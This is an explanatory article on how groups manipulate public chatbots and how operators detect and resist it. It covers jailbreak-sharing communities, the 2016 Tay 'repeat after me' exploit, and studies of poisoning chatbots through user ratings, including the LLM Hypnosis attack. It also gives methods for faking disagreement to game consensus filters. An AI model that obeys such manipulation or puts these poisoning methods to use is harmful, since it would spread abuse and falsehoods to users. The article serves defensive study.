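# Coordinated manipulation of public chatbots: how groups do it, how it is detected and what stops it

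## What is coordinated manipulation of a public chatbot?

A public chatbot is a conversational AI system that anyone can use, sometimes after signing up for an easily obtained account. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok are the best-known examples, and many smaller ones answer customers' questions for shops, banks and airlines. A chatbot's operator is the company or person that runs it and can change its instructions, filters and access rules. Coordinated manipulation is an effort by several people, or by one person with several accounts, to make the chatbot produce output its operator does not want. That output may be abuse, slander against a real person, dangerous instructions or a false answer to an ordinary question. In 2016 Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post racist messages, and X users have since got Grok, which replies in public threads there, to produce insults and profanity.

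Current chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to continue text plausibly by training on very large amounts of it. Further training teaches the model to follow instructions and to refuse some requests. The model's output depends heavily on the text it is given, and much of that text comes from people the operator does not control.

### The path of a message

Suppose someone on a social network asks the network's chatbot, in a public thread, whether a town's mayor really sold a park to a relative.

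The service first checks the account. It may refuse an account that the operator has banned or that has exceeded its rate limit, the cap on how many requests an account, address or device may make in a given time. Some operators also try to stop bad accounts before they send anything. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), for example, mentions defences against fraudulent account creation. An input filter then examines the message, usually with a classifier, a model that labels a message or reply, for example as allowed or forbidden. Anthropic's developer guide *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* recommends a small, cheap model for this screening.

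If the message passes, software assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads when it writes a reply. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, comes near the top. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as a helpful and concise financial assistant. The earlier messages in the thread, whoever wrote them, come next, followed by the new question. The model's training may have ended before the sale of the park, so the software may also fetch outside text, such as news pages or recent posts, and add it to the context. This step is called retrieval.

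Each piece of the context is labelled by source. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, distinguishes messages from OpenAI, the developer of an application, the user, the model and tools such as a web browser. A shop that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model writes its standing instructions as developer messages. OpenAI's instructions outrank the developer's, which outrank the user's. Tool results and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. If a web page about the mayor contains a command to call the mayor a thief, the model should ignore the command.

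Training produces this behaviour, but imperfectly. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models do not yet fully match the document. NIST attributes many of the security problems of such systems to the fact that the model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so it can treat data as instructions. NIST compares the flaw to the one behind SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

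The model now writes its answer, and an output filter may check it before anyone sees it. Real systems don't always follow this order. Anthropic runs several classifiers during a conversation. When one detects a likely attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can immediately add instructions to the system prompt, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the reply altogether. The answer is then published, and in a public thread anyone can read what it says about the mayor, whereas in a private chat only the user sees it.

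The exchange may also become training data, because some operators use conversations to improve later models. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 people in the UK who used a chatbot at least weekly and found that 54% did not know their data could be used this way.

### Where users can act

Users can influence a public chatbot at four points: the messages they send, a shared conversation, the text the chatbot retrieves, and the data or ratings it learns from.

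The message is the most accessible of these, since anyone with an account can write one. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets a model to break the rules it was trained or told to follow. Prompt injection is text in a model's context that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. A message can be both, as when a user types a command that overrides the system prompt and the model then produces forbidden material. NIST calls prompt injection direct when the user supplies the text and indirect when it arrives through an outside resource, while *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026), a taxonomy of attacks on language models, uses "prompt injection" only for text from outside sources. Counts of "injection attacks" from different papers may therefore measure different things.

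In a shared conversation, one person's words become part of the context for another person's question. Someone might call the mayor corrupt in ten posts before a stranger asks the chatbot for a summary. Anthropic distinguishes attacks by the user from attacks in which a trusted user asks the chatbot to process hostile material from elsewhere. A public thread fits neither description well, because every participant is a source of material for the others and may also be a user. Such threads are common, and *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collected 182,707 of them involving Grok from about seven months of 2025.

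People can influence a chatbot without ever talking to it by editing a web page, profile or document that it may later retrieve. The text may contain an indirect prompt injection, but a false statement about the park sale can mislead even a model that ignores commands in retrieved text, because the model treats the page as evidence. An edited page can also affect more people than a message can, since the chatbot may retrieve it for everyone who asks about the mayor.

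Manipulation through training data and ratings takes effect most slowly. Developers train models partly on examples and ratings from large numbers of people, and NIST lists both of these training stages as possible targets of data poisoning, in which an attacker controls some of the training data. A successful attack changes the model itself, so it can affect people who never saw the poisoned material. But the attack only works if the operator chooses to use the attackers' contributions.

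### Four forms of coordination

In the simplest form of coordinated manipulation, many people message the same chatbot within hours or days of one another, often in the same thread and with the same goal. They may know one another only from a forum post that urged them to join in.

Members of a community that shares working prompts don't have to act at the same time. One member finds wording that gets past a refusal, others copy and adapt it, and someone may use it months later. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023), in *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, interviewed 28 people who did this sort of probing in the weeks after ChatGPT's release. Their community was spread over Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, and one interviewee estimated that its active core on Twitter was a dozen people at most. Most interviewees did not belong to a formal team, but the researchers classed the activity as a team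 effort because participants built on each other's published results.

One person or organisation can also run many accounts. Such an account network looks like a set of independent users, but software may write all its messages. Other people plant text for the chatbot to find. They might put the same claim on a dozen sites so that it appears to have a dozen sources. A group can combine these methods, for instance by planting a story and then having a crowd ask about it.

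Many people do similar things for their own reasons, without coordinating with anyone. Grosse and Ebert surveyed weekly chatbot users in June and July 2024, and about 28% said they had deliberately tried to make a chatbot give them something it had refused. Weekly users made up 36% of the adults screened for the survey, which implies that about one in ten UK adults had tried this, at least among people who take online surveys. The definition is broad enough to include people whose chatbot had misread a harmless request. Still, an operator with millions of users should expect a steady stream of people trying to get round refusals on their own.

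Attempts to manipulate a chatbot are coordinated when they depend on one another through a shared plan, shared information or common control. An operator cannot see any of these directly, because its records contain only accounts, times and text, while any agreement sits in a group chat on another service. Hundreds of nearly identical messages may come from an organised raid, or from strangers who all saw the same viral screenshot. A careful account network will vary its wording and timing to look like unconnected users. Anthropic looks for patterns across many accounts and also watches social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums, where evidence of planning is more likely to appear.

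Some cases fall between coordinated and individual manipulation, and no amount of evidence would settle them. For example, a person who copies a prompt from a public post has used a group's knowledge without joining the group. The distinction hardly matters for the harm done by a single reply, but it matters a good deal for how to respond. Closing a network's accounts removes the attackers, but if several thousand curious people have copied the prompt, closing their accounts removes customers and leaves the flaw in place.

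### Why numbers help

A chatbot's replies vary. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, and users phrase the same request in different ways, so a request that fails 999 times may succeed on the thousandth. Let *p* be the chance that a single try succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − *p*, and if the tries are independent, the chance that all *n* of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one success is therefore

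1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If a defence holds 99.9% of the time (*p* = 0.001) and a crowd makes 5,000 tries, the chance that every try fails is 0.999^5,000, or about 0.0067. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 99.3%. The table also includes a defence ten times as strong.

| Number of tries | Chance of at least one success, *p* = 0.001 | Chance of at least one success, *p* = 0.0001 |
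|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 9.5% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 39.3% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |

If a chatbot's defences improve so that only a tenth as many attempts succeed, a group must make ten times as many attempts to get the same result. That is a serious obstacle for a lone user, but a large forum or a set of automated accounts can make the extra attempts.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, applied the formula to records of repeated jailbreak attempts against versions of Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3, using 159 harmful requests from a standard test set. For each request, the remaining chance of failure shrank exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average over all requests improved far more slowly. If *S* is the average success rate after *k* attempts, −log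 *S* fell roughly as *ak*^(−*b*), a power law with constants *a* and *b*. This happens because the requests differ in difficulty. A few have a very small *p*, and these keep the average low long after the easy ones have succeeded. The smaller Llama model was an exception, because every request succeeded against it within the available number of attempts.

A group's choice of target therefore matters as much as its size. A group that will accept any embarrassing reply can go after the easiest request. But if it wants one well-defended answer, its chance of success per try, *p*, may be so small that 5,000 tries all fail, and if *p* is zero, no number of tries will work.

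Treating tries as independent is a simplification that can overestimate or underestimate a group's success. If 5,000 people paste in the same sentence and the model always refuses it, they have in effect made one try. Sharing a successful wording, by contrast, can greatly increase the number of successes. With *p* = 0.001 and no communication, 5,000 tries produce five successes on average. Now suppose the first person to succeed publishes the wording, and it works half the time for anyone who copies it. The first success comes after about 1,000 tries on average, and the remaining 4,000 or so then produce about 2,000 more. Sharing doesn't make the first success come sooner in this example, but in practice people also share near misses, which raises *p* before anyone has succeeded.

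When attackers publish a prompt that works, the operator can read it too, so others can use it only until the operator fixes the weakness. The people Inie and colleagues interviewed found prompts fragile because companies kept updating their models against them, and some public collections of jailbreaks became a resource for developers.

### What the group stands to gain

Most security measures aim for a low failure rate, but a group that wants to cause public embarrassment needs only one failure. Migliarini and colleagues ran an automated toxicity detector over Grok's replies, and it flagged 366 of them, or 0.09%, mostly for obscene language and insults. The researchers treat the figure as a lower bound because the platform may have deleted the worst replies before they could collect them. The rate is good as an average, but it still leaves hundreds of replies that someone could circulate.

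One of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed saw little harm in a rude reply that only the person who provoked it would read. But if a chatbot can mention other people on social media, someone can use it to abuse a third party through the operator's own account. Screenshots make the difference between private and public replies smaller, because they can show a private reply to the public and remain after the operator deletes the original. Another interviewee had posted ChatGPT's rewrite of a rap song in the style of Chaucer and estimated that 100,000 people saw it. That post was harmless, but a harmful reply could reach as many people.

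People do much of this for amusement. Among Grosse and Ebert's respondents who had tried to get past a refusal, 121 gave entertainment as a reason, 129 wanted to explore the chatbot's abilities and limits, and 120 wanted specific information. Many gave more than one reason. Those seeking information include people who want forbidden content for its own sake. They gain nothing from publicity and have some reason to avoid it, since a widely known jailbreak soon stops working.

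The motive can be political when people treat a chatbot as a referee. Migliarini and colleagues found users asking Grok to rule on elections, wars and vaccine safety in front of an audience. A favourable verdict from an apparently neutral machine is useful to either side, so partisans have a reason to manipulate the question, the thread or the sources. The data show that people want such verdicts, but do not establish that organised campaigns produced them. People who run account networks care more about money, and may want a chatbot to write spam or propaganda in bulk. Anthropic lists automated influence operations as a kind of misuse that may be visible only when investigators look at many interactions together.

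Others attack chatbots to improve them. In 2023 TRT World reported on plans for thousands of people to test models from OpenAI, Google and other companies at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, with the companies' agreement. Several people whom Inie and colleagues interviewed for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* said that they published chatbots' failures in order to warn the public or the developers. The researchers recruited people who shared their work openly, so their accounts are little evidence about anyone with worse intentions. Even well-meaning testers also cannot control what readers do with a published prompt. One interviewee who had collected jailbreaks in a blog post received a complaint that the publicity was turning them into a craze.

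## How did Twitter users get Microsoft's Tay to post abuse?

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. The company took it offline about 16 hours later, after it had praised Hitler, denied the Holocaust and insulted a well-known game developer. Twitter users dictated many of the worst tweets word for word, so the surviving evidence only partly supports the usual explanation that they taught Tay to be racist.

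### From launch to apology

Microsoft's research division and Bing search team developed Tay for Americans aged 18 to 24. It told jokes, played games, commented on people's selfies and wrote in slang, according to Neff and Nagy's *Talking to Bots* (2016). Microsoft had trained it partly on banter from improvisational comedians. Tay predated today's large language models and worked at least partly by searching stored conversations and ranking possible replies.

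On launch day, one of Tay's developers told BuzzFeed that the bot got smarter the more people talked to it, as Walker (2016) reported in *Reason*. Microsoft had prepared for some trouble by giving Tay canned, safe answers on certain topics, including the death of Eric Garner, whom New York police killed in 2014. Russell Thomas, a doctoral student who examined the case on his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), found what looked like a similar rule for Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry.

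Thomas also reconstructed how users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, targeted Tay. A thread about the chatbot opened on /pol/, the board's politics section, at 11:00 on launch day. For nearly six hours its readers sent Tay provocations more or less at random and showed no sign of knowing how it worked. At about 16:50 a Twitter user stumbled on a function that made Tay repeat any text that followed the words "repeat after me". Five minutes later someone posted instructions on /pol/, with an example showing that they worked, which let anyone copy the method. Thomas gives no time zone, so it is unclear how much longer Tay stayed online. Users of 8chan, a similar board, joined in, and according to a press report that Neff and Nagy cite, people on both boards shared screenshots of their private conversations with Tay.

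Tay signed off shortly after midnight on 24 March with a message about needing sleep. Microsoft began deleting offensive tweets later that morning. It also blocked some of the users who had provoked them, according to Quartz's *Microsoft's AI millennial chatbot became a racist jerk*.

Sources differ on how many tweets Tay had posted. The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft's AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), published the day after the launch, put the total at more than 96,000. Neff and Nagy give more than 93,000 as of the end of April. Microsoft's deletions may explain the difference, though that explanation is in neither source. The higher figure works out to about 100 tweets a minute.

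On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, published an apology. He blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" that had exploited a vulnerability, and said Microsoft took full responsibility for not foreseeing it. He added that the company would bring Tay back only when it was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent.

Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online five days later during testing, according to the University of Texas case study Ethics Unwrapped. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop, telling its more than 200,000 followers several times a second that they were too fast and should rest. Microsoft took it down again and made the account private. Tay never came back, and in December 2016 the company released a successor, Zo.

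### Repetition on command

Davi Ottenheimer, who writes the security blog flyingpenguin, noticed Tay's repetition function while the chatbot was still online. The blog's *Repeat After Me* (2016) explains how people used it. A user told Tay to repeat what came next, Tay agreed, the user sent something offensive, and Tay posted the same words under its own name. The user could then screenshot only the last tweet, so people who saw the picture could not tell that Tay was repeating the user's words.

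There is good evidence that users often dictated abuse to Tay, since their commands were visible in public threads until Microsoft deleted the tweets, but it is harder to say how often. Ottenheimer reported that he looked at tens of thousands of tweets and that dictation was almost always the cause of the objectionable ones. However, he published only a small sample, which he acknowledged was not random. The Verge also searched Tay's tweets and reached a weaker conclusion, that many of the nastiest were copied from users but some of the stranger ones were not. Ottenheimer cited that article as support, but it only partly supports his conclusion.

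The function's origin is still unknown. Thomas guessed that developers had added it for their own testing and forgotten to remove it. A reader then pointed out that chatbots of the 1990s had similar commands, so Thomas looked at ALICE in Exploring Possibility Space's *Microsoft #TAYFAIL Smoking Gun* (2016). ALICE is a free chatbot that runs on written rules, each pairing a phrase from the user with a reply. Its rules included entries for both "repeat after me" and "repeat this", and Thomas concluded that Microsoft had used ALICE or something like it.

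Tay's behavior matches ALICE's less closely than the title suggests. When Thomas tried ALICE, "repeat this" made it echo the user's text, but "repeat after me", the command that worked on Tay, produced only three dots. In another version of the rules, the same command produced a request to stop playing word games. Such commands were familiar in older chatbots, which makes it plausible that Tay had a built-in rule, but the comparison does not show that Microsoft borrowed it from ALICE. Tay might instead have learned to repeat text from conversations in its training data, since people sometimes ask each other to repeat things. Microsoft has never said which explanation is correct.

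### Leading questions

Some of Tay's offensive tweets were its own replies to subjects users raised, not text they had told it to repeat. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up. Users also sent it pictures of Hitler through the photo feature meant for selfies, and it replied with inappropriate comments.

Users can easily lead a system in this way if it picks replies by how well they match the question. If most of the stored text that resembles a question about a conspiracy theory comes from believers, a well-matched reply will probably endorse the theory. Tay's inconsistency fits this explanation, since a chatbot that users had shifted toward one view would presumably have been more consistent. The Verge found that within 15 hours Tay had called feminism a cancer and also professed to love it. It also gave two opposite opinions of Caitlyn Jenner,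 a transgender celebrity, without being told to repeat either.

Tay's best-known unprompted reply came during an ordinary conversation, when someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist. Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". The question was not a leading one, and The Washington Post used the reply as evidence that repetition could not explain all of Tay's abusive posts. Thomas thought the sentence looked typical of software that recombines phrases from a large body of text, and that Tay had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism without understanding the subject.

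Tay's training data may have contained plenty of offensive material before Microsoft launched the chatbot. Microsoft said it had cleaned and filtered the public data it used, but did not release the data or explain the filtering. MIT Technology Review described the training set as "a bunch of nasty tweets". If that is right, Tay could have posted some of its abuse without attackers.

### Did the abuse change Tay?

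Many accounts make a stronger claim, that users' messages altered Tay and made it abusive towards other people. MITRE ATLAS, a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, files the case under "Tay Poisoning" and says that abusive tweets eventually led Tay to produce similar material for other users. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces the catalogue's longer account, adds that attackers used the repetition function to skew Tay's data, after which Tay repeated the language unprompted to innocent users. A memo from the Israeli research institute INSS (July 2026) also lists Tay among real-world cases of data poisoning.

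Microsoft's own statements are the main support for this claim. The company advertised that Tay learned from conversation, and told Business Insider on 24 March that "as it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate". But "learning" could mean that Tay remembered what a particular user had said earlier, added public tweets to its store of possible replies, or saved conversations for engineers to use in a later version. Only the second would have let one user's abuse reach another user the same day.

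Thomas at first wrote that Tay reused dictated phrases in later conversations. Later that day he added a correction. He had searched for examples of this and found none, and now thought Tay had only repeated the text immediately after the command. His search was informal, and Microsoft had already deleted many tweets, so his failure to find examples is suggestive but far from conclusive.

To show that Tay retained what users taught it, someone would need to find a distinctive phrase that one user had fed it, show that the phrase was absent from the original data, and then find Tay using it with an unconnected person. An operator with full records can sometimes do this. One programmer, whose comment Thomas quoted, ran a chatbot that turned racist within a day or two, and used its logs to trace the change to a single hostile user. Microsoft published no such analysis of Tay. Users may have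 changed Tay, but this remains unproven, although the catalogues present it as fact.

Each method needs a different fix. A developer can delete a command that echoes text, and can handle leading questions with better data and filters on replies. To prevent poisoning, the developer has to control which conversations the system learns from. Developers of later chatbots trained on users' messages face the same problem.

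### Was it a coordinated attack?

Microsoft's explanation changed within two days. In its statement to Business Insider, the company described the offensive replies as a by-product of Tay learning from users. In another early statement, quoted in DW's *A racist machine*, it blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills". Lee's apology then described an attack on a vulnerability but, as PCWorld noted, did not explain how the attack worked.

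The 4chan threads support calling the attack "coordinated", since people there encouraged one another and shared a method that worked. The threads do not show how many people took part or what share of the offensive tweets they caused. Anyone who saw one of the slurs Tay repeated on Twitter could read the command above it and try it without visiting 4chan. MITRE ATLAS lists 4chan users as the attackers, but it also lists Microsoft as the source of the report, so its entry adds little independent confirmation.

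Coordination also explains only some of Tay's output. It accounts well for the slurs that users dictated and the many questions about Hitler, but it had nothing to do with the reply about Gervais, which came from an ordinary chat.

### XiaoIce and the case for Microsoft's confidence

Microsoft had some reason to expect a better result. It had run a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China since 2014, with no widely reported incident of this kind before Tay's launch. People talked to XiaoIce on the social networks Weibo and WeChat, including for jokes and for comfort after a break-up. Neff and Nagy report 20 million registered users and more than 10 billion conversations by 2016, while Lee, quoted in Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots*, said some 40 million people used it.

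Neff and Nagy compare Tay with XiaoIce to argue that a chatbot's behaviour depends on its setting as well as its code. The record does not support their stronger claim that the same code became a racist sociopath when it met American users. Microsoft based Tay on XiaoIce's technology, but the two chatbots differed in language, persona and training data, and nobody outside the company knows whether XiaoIce had a repetition function.

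The settings also differed in several ways. Chinese social networks were less public than Twitter, so a rude reply would have reached fewer people and pranksters would have had less reason to seek one. The Santa Clara case study quotes a writer for the technology site Ars Technica who pointed to China's controls on speech. Twitter already had a serious harassment problem, and no group like the one on /pol/ is known to have targeted XiaoIce. With only two chatbots and this many differences, it is impossible to tell which differences mattered, so the comparison is poor evidence that Chinese users were simply better behaved.

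Tay's failure shows why a long trouble-free record can mislead. XiaoIce's billions of conversations were mostly with people who wanted a pleasant chat. Those conversations gave a good estimate of how often the software offended such people by mistake, but they were a poor guide to how it would respond to thousands of people trying to make it fail.

### Should Microsoft have seen it coming?

Critics thought the danger was obvious. Tay insulted the game developer Zoe Quinn, a target of Gamergate, who posted a screenshot of the tweet (Fortune, 2016). Quinn wrote that by 2016 any designer who had not asked how a product could be used to hurt someone had failed. The investor and writer Azeem Azhar said that Tay should have refused to discuss words such as "genocide" and should never have been able to repeat comments. Microsoft's rule about Gamergate supports the criticism, because it suggests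 that the developers had thought about the campaign, yet Tay still attacked one of the women the campaign had targeted.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky argue more generally, in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017), that developers cannot predict how software will behave if it changes itself in response to the public. Developers should therefore expect surprises and limit the damage in advance, even if they cannot foresee a particular attack. Lee had written that Microsoft filtered Tay's output, ran user studies and stress-tested it. The researchers take this as proof that the company knew harm was possible, and conclude that not knowing what Tay would do did not excuse releasing it.

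This argument assumes that learning caused the abusive tweets. If the repetition function was a fixed rule, the unpredictability of learning software had little to do with the worst of them. Microsoft would be no less at fault in that case, because ordinary testing can find a command that makes a public account post anything. Thomas blamed poor quality control for this reason.

Miller and colleagues also say that staff should have monitored Tay closely for at least its first 24 hours. They argue that the right kind of monitoring would have kept every offensive tweet from the public and prevented the attackers from knowing whether they had succeeded. Staff would have had to approve each tweet before it appeared. At 100 tweets a minute and ten seconds per tweet, this would have required about 17 people working without a break, and more at busy times. Microsoft could have afforded this, or could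 have let in fewer users at first. Deleting offensive tweets after they appeared would have been cheaper, but people would have had time to take screenshots.

### Who was responsible?

Public reaction split over whether to blame people or technology. Neff and Nagy read 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found two main themes. Some people saw Tay as a victim that had absorbed the worst of humanity, and others saw it as a threat, the first sign of machines out of control. Neff and Nagy reject both views and propose what they call symbiotic agency, the idea that Tay's behaviour came from designers, users and software acting together. They studied perceptions of Tay and say they did not try to explain how it worked. Their idea describes the case well, but it doesn't identify who should have acted differently.

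*Tay is you. The attribution of responsibility in the algorithmic culture* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) analysed 56 news stories about Tay in English and Spanish and found that 40% blamed Twitter users and 17% blamed Microsoft. A third of the stories described an orchestrated attack, in line with Lee's apology. A third also treated Tay as a person or a "baby robot" that its abusers had harmed, while only 12% counted women or ethnic and religious minorities among those harmed. The percentages may not hold for the press as a whole, because the sample came from outlets prominent in Spain and its stated period, April to November 2016, would leave out the first week of coverage.

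Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues separate responsibility from accountability, the duty to explain what happened and answer for it. Everyone who took part shares responsibility. Users are accountable for the messages they wrote, but only those who designed Tay and put it on Twitter are accountable for what it posted. On this view, the malice of the people on /pol/ does not excuse Microsoft, which alone could have removed the repetition function or held back the tweets. An apology is not enough either, because accountability includes explaining the failure so that others can avoid it. Microsoft has never published that explanation, and in 2026 users found that they could get Grok to repeat text from their profiles.

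## Can a group change what a chatbot learns from its users?

A group can change what a chatbot tells other people if the operator trains the model on users' messages or ratings. Researchers have done this to small models in experiments. Nobody has publicly documented a coordinated group doing it to a deployed chatbot since Tay, and the evidence that one did it to Tay is weak.

### Context, memory and retraining

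A chatbot can seem to learn during a conversation because earlier messages stay in its context, but the model does not change, and other conversations are unaffected.

Saved memory lasts longer because the software stores a short note about the user and adds it to the context later. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how Meta's chatbot of that name could turn a message about a pet into the note "I have a black cat". Such notes normally belong to one user, so a false one misleads only the person who supplied it. A group could mislead other users this way only if the operator let users share a memory.

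Retraining can affect every user, because it changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. The operator may train the model to imitate what users write, or use their ratings to make particular replies more or less likely. This usually happens some time after the conversations. Meta trained BlenderBot 3 in large batches and did not update it while people talked to it, according to a footnote in the BlenderBot 3 report, although Meta advertised it as learning continually. Staff can use the delay to inspect the data, and a crowd doesn't get the quick, visible results that make a raid entertaining.

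### BlenderBot 3's public trial

Meta put BlenderBot 3 on a public website in August 2022, for adults in the United States, partly to study how a chatbot could learn from the public when some users are hostile. Users could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down and choose a reason for disliking it. A classifier and a list of keywords checked both sides of the conversation, and the chatbot changed the subject when either flagged a message.

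In the first 9,197 messages from the largest version, users liked 4.0% of replies. They flagged 1.15% as off topic, 1.10% as nonsensical or incorrect, and 0.16%, or about 15 messages, as rude or inappropriate. These flags undercount bad replies because most people who see one don't complain. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed 227,637 later conversations. Users had flagged 0.10% of replies as inappropriate, but paid annotators put the rate at 1.1%.

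About a quarter of those conversations were adversarial, meaning that the safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of the messages. The annotators judged 23% of the human messages in them inappropriate, so a model that imitated its users would have had many abusive messages to copy. When Xu and colleagues trained a small version on everything users had written, its score on an automatic measure of quality fell from 83.3% to 79.0%.

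Selective training worked much better. The researchers built a reward model, which predicts whether people would rate a reply as good, and used it to choose which of the chatbot's own replies to encourage or discourage. Human evaluators judged 94.4% of the retrained chatbot's replies good, compared with 85.3% for the original. A chatbot can therefore improve by learning from a partly hostile public if the operator controls what it learns from.

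### Finding the trolls

Dishonest ratings are harder to spot than abusive messages, because a thumbs up looks the same whoever gives it. Meta's researchers addressed this in Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, whose subtitle promises to find the helpers and ignore the trolls. Their task was to train a classifier to recognise offensive messages from labels that users supplied, when some of the users lied. The most successful method has four steps:

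1. Split the labelled messages into several parts and train a model on all but one of them.
2. Predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeat until every label has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
3. Count how often each user's labels disagree with the predictions, and discard everything from users who disagree too often.
4. Discard any other label that disagrees with its prediction, then train the final classifier on the rest.

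The method compares users only indirectly. Each model is trained mostly on other people's labels, so a user scores well by agreeing with the majority.

A softer version scores each label partly on the user's record, without banning anyone. The score is α*f* + (1 − α)*g*, where *f* is the probability the model gives to that label, *g* is the average of *f* over the same user's other labels, and α sets the balance between them. Suppose two users call a message safe and the model gives that label a probability of 0.1. With α = 0.5, a user whose other labels average 0.9 gets a score of 0.5, while one whose other labels average 0.3 gets 0.2. If the cut-off is 0.4, only the first user's label is kept.

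Ju and colleagues tested these methods on SafetyMix, a benchmark that combines real messages with simulated trolls. In the main test, half the users were trolls, who gave the wrong label 80% of the time.

| Method | Error with no trolls | Error with half trolls |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 4% | 31% |
| Discard suspicious labels | 5% | 19% |
| Discard suspicious users | 6% | 23% |
| Discard both | 5% | 12% |
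| Softer user score | 4% | 15% |
| Perfect removal of trolls' data | 4% | 8% |

These are large gains, but the test was small, with about 200 training messages, ten per user. It was also easier than "half trolls" suggests, because if half the users are wrong 80% of the time, only 40% of all labels are wrong.

The methods failed against what the researchers call gaslight trolls, who send only subtly offensive messages and label them all safe. Discarding suspicious users and labels raised the error rate from 21% to 28%. No user in the data had labelled such messages correctly, so the model had no correct examples of them to learn from.

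When Xu and colleagues later applied the user-based filter to 94,428 real ratings of BlenderBot 3, the accuracy of the resulting reward model rose only from 80.7% to 82.0%. Training on 22,928 labels from paid annotators instead gave 88.8%. The gain from filtering was probably small partly because most of the hostile users rated honestly. Even in adversarial conversations, annotators agreed that 81% of the replies users had liked were good. The filter had few deliberate lies to remove, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would work against an organised group.

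### When the group is the majority

Suppose 35 people each rate ten replies from a chatbot. Nine are ordinary, and everyone rates them honestly. The tenth falsely states that the mayor sold the park to a relative. Thirty of the raters belong to a group that wants to spread this claim, and they approve of the reply, while the other five do not.

A model trained on these ratings will probably predict approval for the tenth reply, since 86% of its raters approved. The group's members then have better records than the honest raters, because they agree with the model on all ten replies rather than nine. If the operator discards users who disagree with the model more than 20% of the time, no one is removed. The next step discards individual ratings that contradict the model. These are the five honest ratings of the tenth reply, and removing them raises approval of the false claim to 100%.

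The group only needs to be large compared with the number of people who rate replies about one mayor, not with the chatbot's whole user base. The filter would work better on a well-known subject, where the model could detect a falsehood using other data.

Looking for odd voting patterns works less well when dishonest voters also cast some normal votes. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (2025) simulated this for Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare replies from two unnamed models and their votes produce a public ranking. When about 20% of the dishonest voters' votes were normal, a detector's accuracy fell to 20%, while the voters lost less than 15% of the boost they had given their chosen model.

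Another approach is to count agreement only when it comes from people who usually disagree. X does this in Community Notes, which lets users write and rate fact-checking notes on posts. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain that the system predicts each rating as

μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ,

where μ is an overall average, *i*ᵤ is how generous the rater usually is, *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is in general, and *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The algorithm chooses the values that best fit all the ratings. If only one political side likes a note, the viewpoint term accounts for its support and *i*ₙ stays low. A note normally needs an *i*ₙ above 0.40 to appear publicly.

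A group can defeat this rule by faking disagreement. Its accounts first rate other notes as if they held opposing views, then all support the same note. In simulations on real data, fewer than ten extra ratings could push up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. The researchers estimated the cost at about $30 per note, mostly for phone-verified accounts. The estimate doesn't account for X's other safeguards, including checks for accounts that repeatedly rate the same notes.

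X has since added a defence that would also suit chatbots. It recalculates a note's score using only ratings that it asked contributors to give, and holds the note back if the result differs too much from the score based on all ratings. Attackers can't choose which accounts X will ask. If it asked 1% of users, a group would need about 100 times as many accounts, according to the researchers' cost model. A chatbot's operator could likewise use feedback only from randomly chosen users, but it would then have to ignore most of the feedback it receives.

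### Planting a claim through ratings

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) investigated what an ordinary user could achieve with only prompts and ratings, without writing the chatbot's replies or directly editing its training data. The attacker prompts the model to produce a chosen falsehood some of the time and gives those replies a thumbs up. If the operator trains on the ratings, the model may repeat the falsehood to people who ask a normal question.

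Most of the experiments trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were dishonest. One falsehood the attacker tried to teach it was that an invented animal, the "wag", lives in the African jungle. Before training, the model chose this over the correct answer in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on how the attacker had worded the prompts. It chose false financial news 34% of the time before training and 81% afterwards. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed, so an operator who checked only such scores would not have noticed the manipulation.

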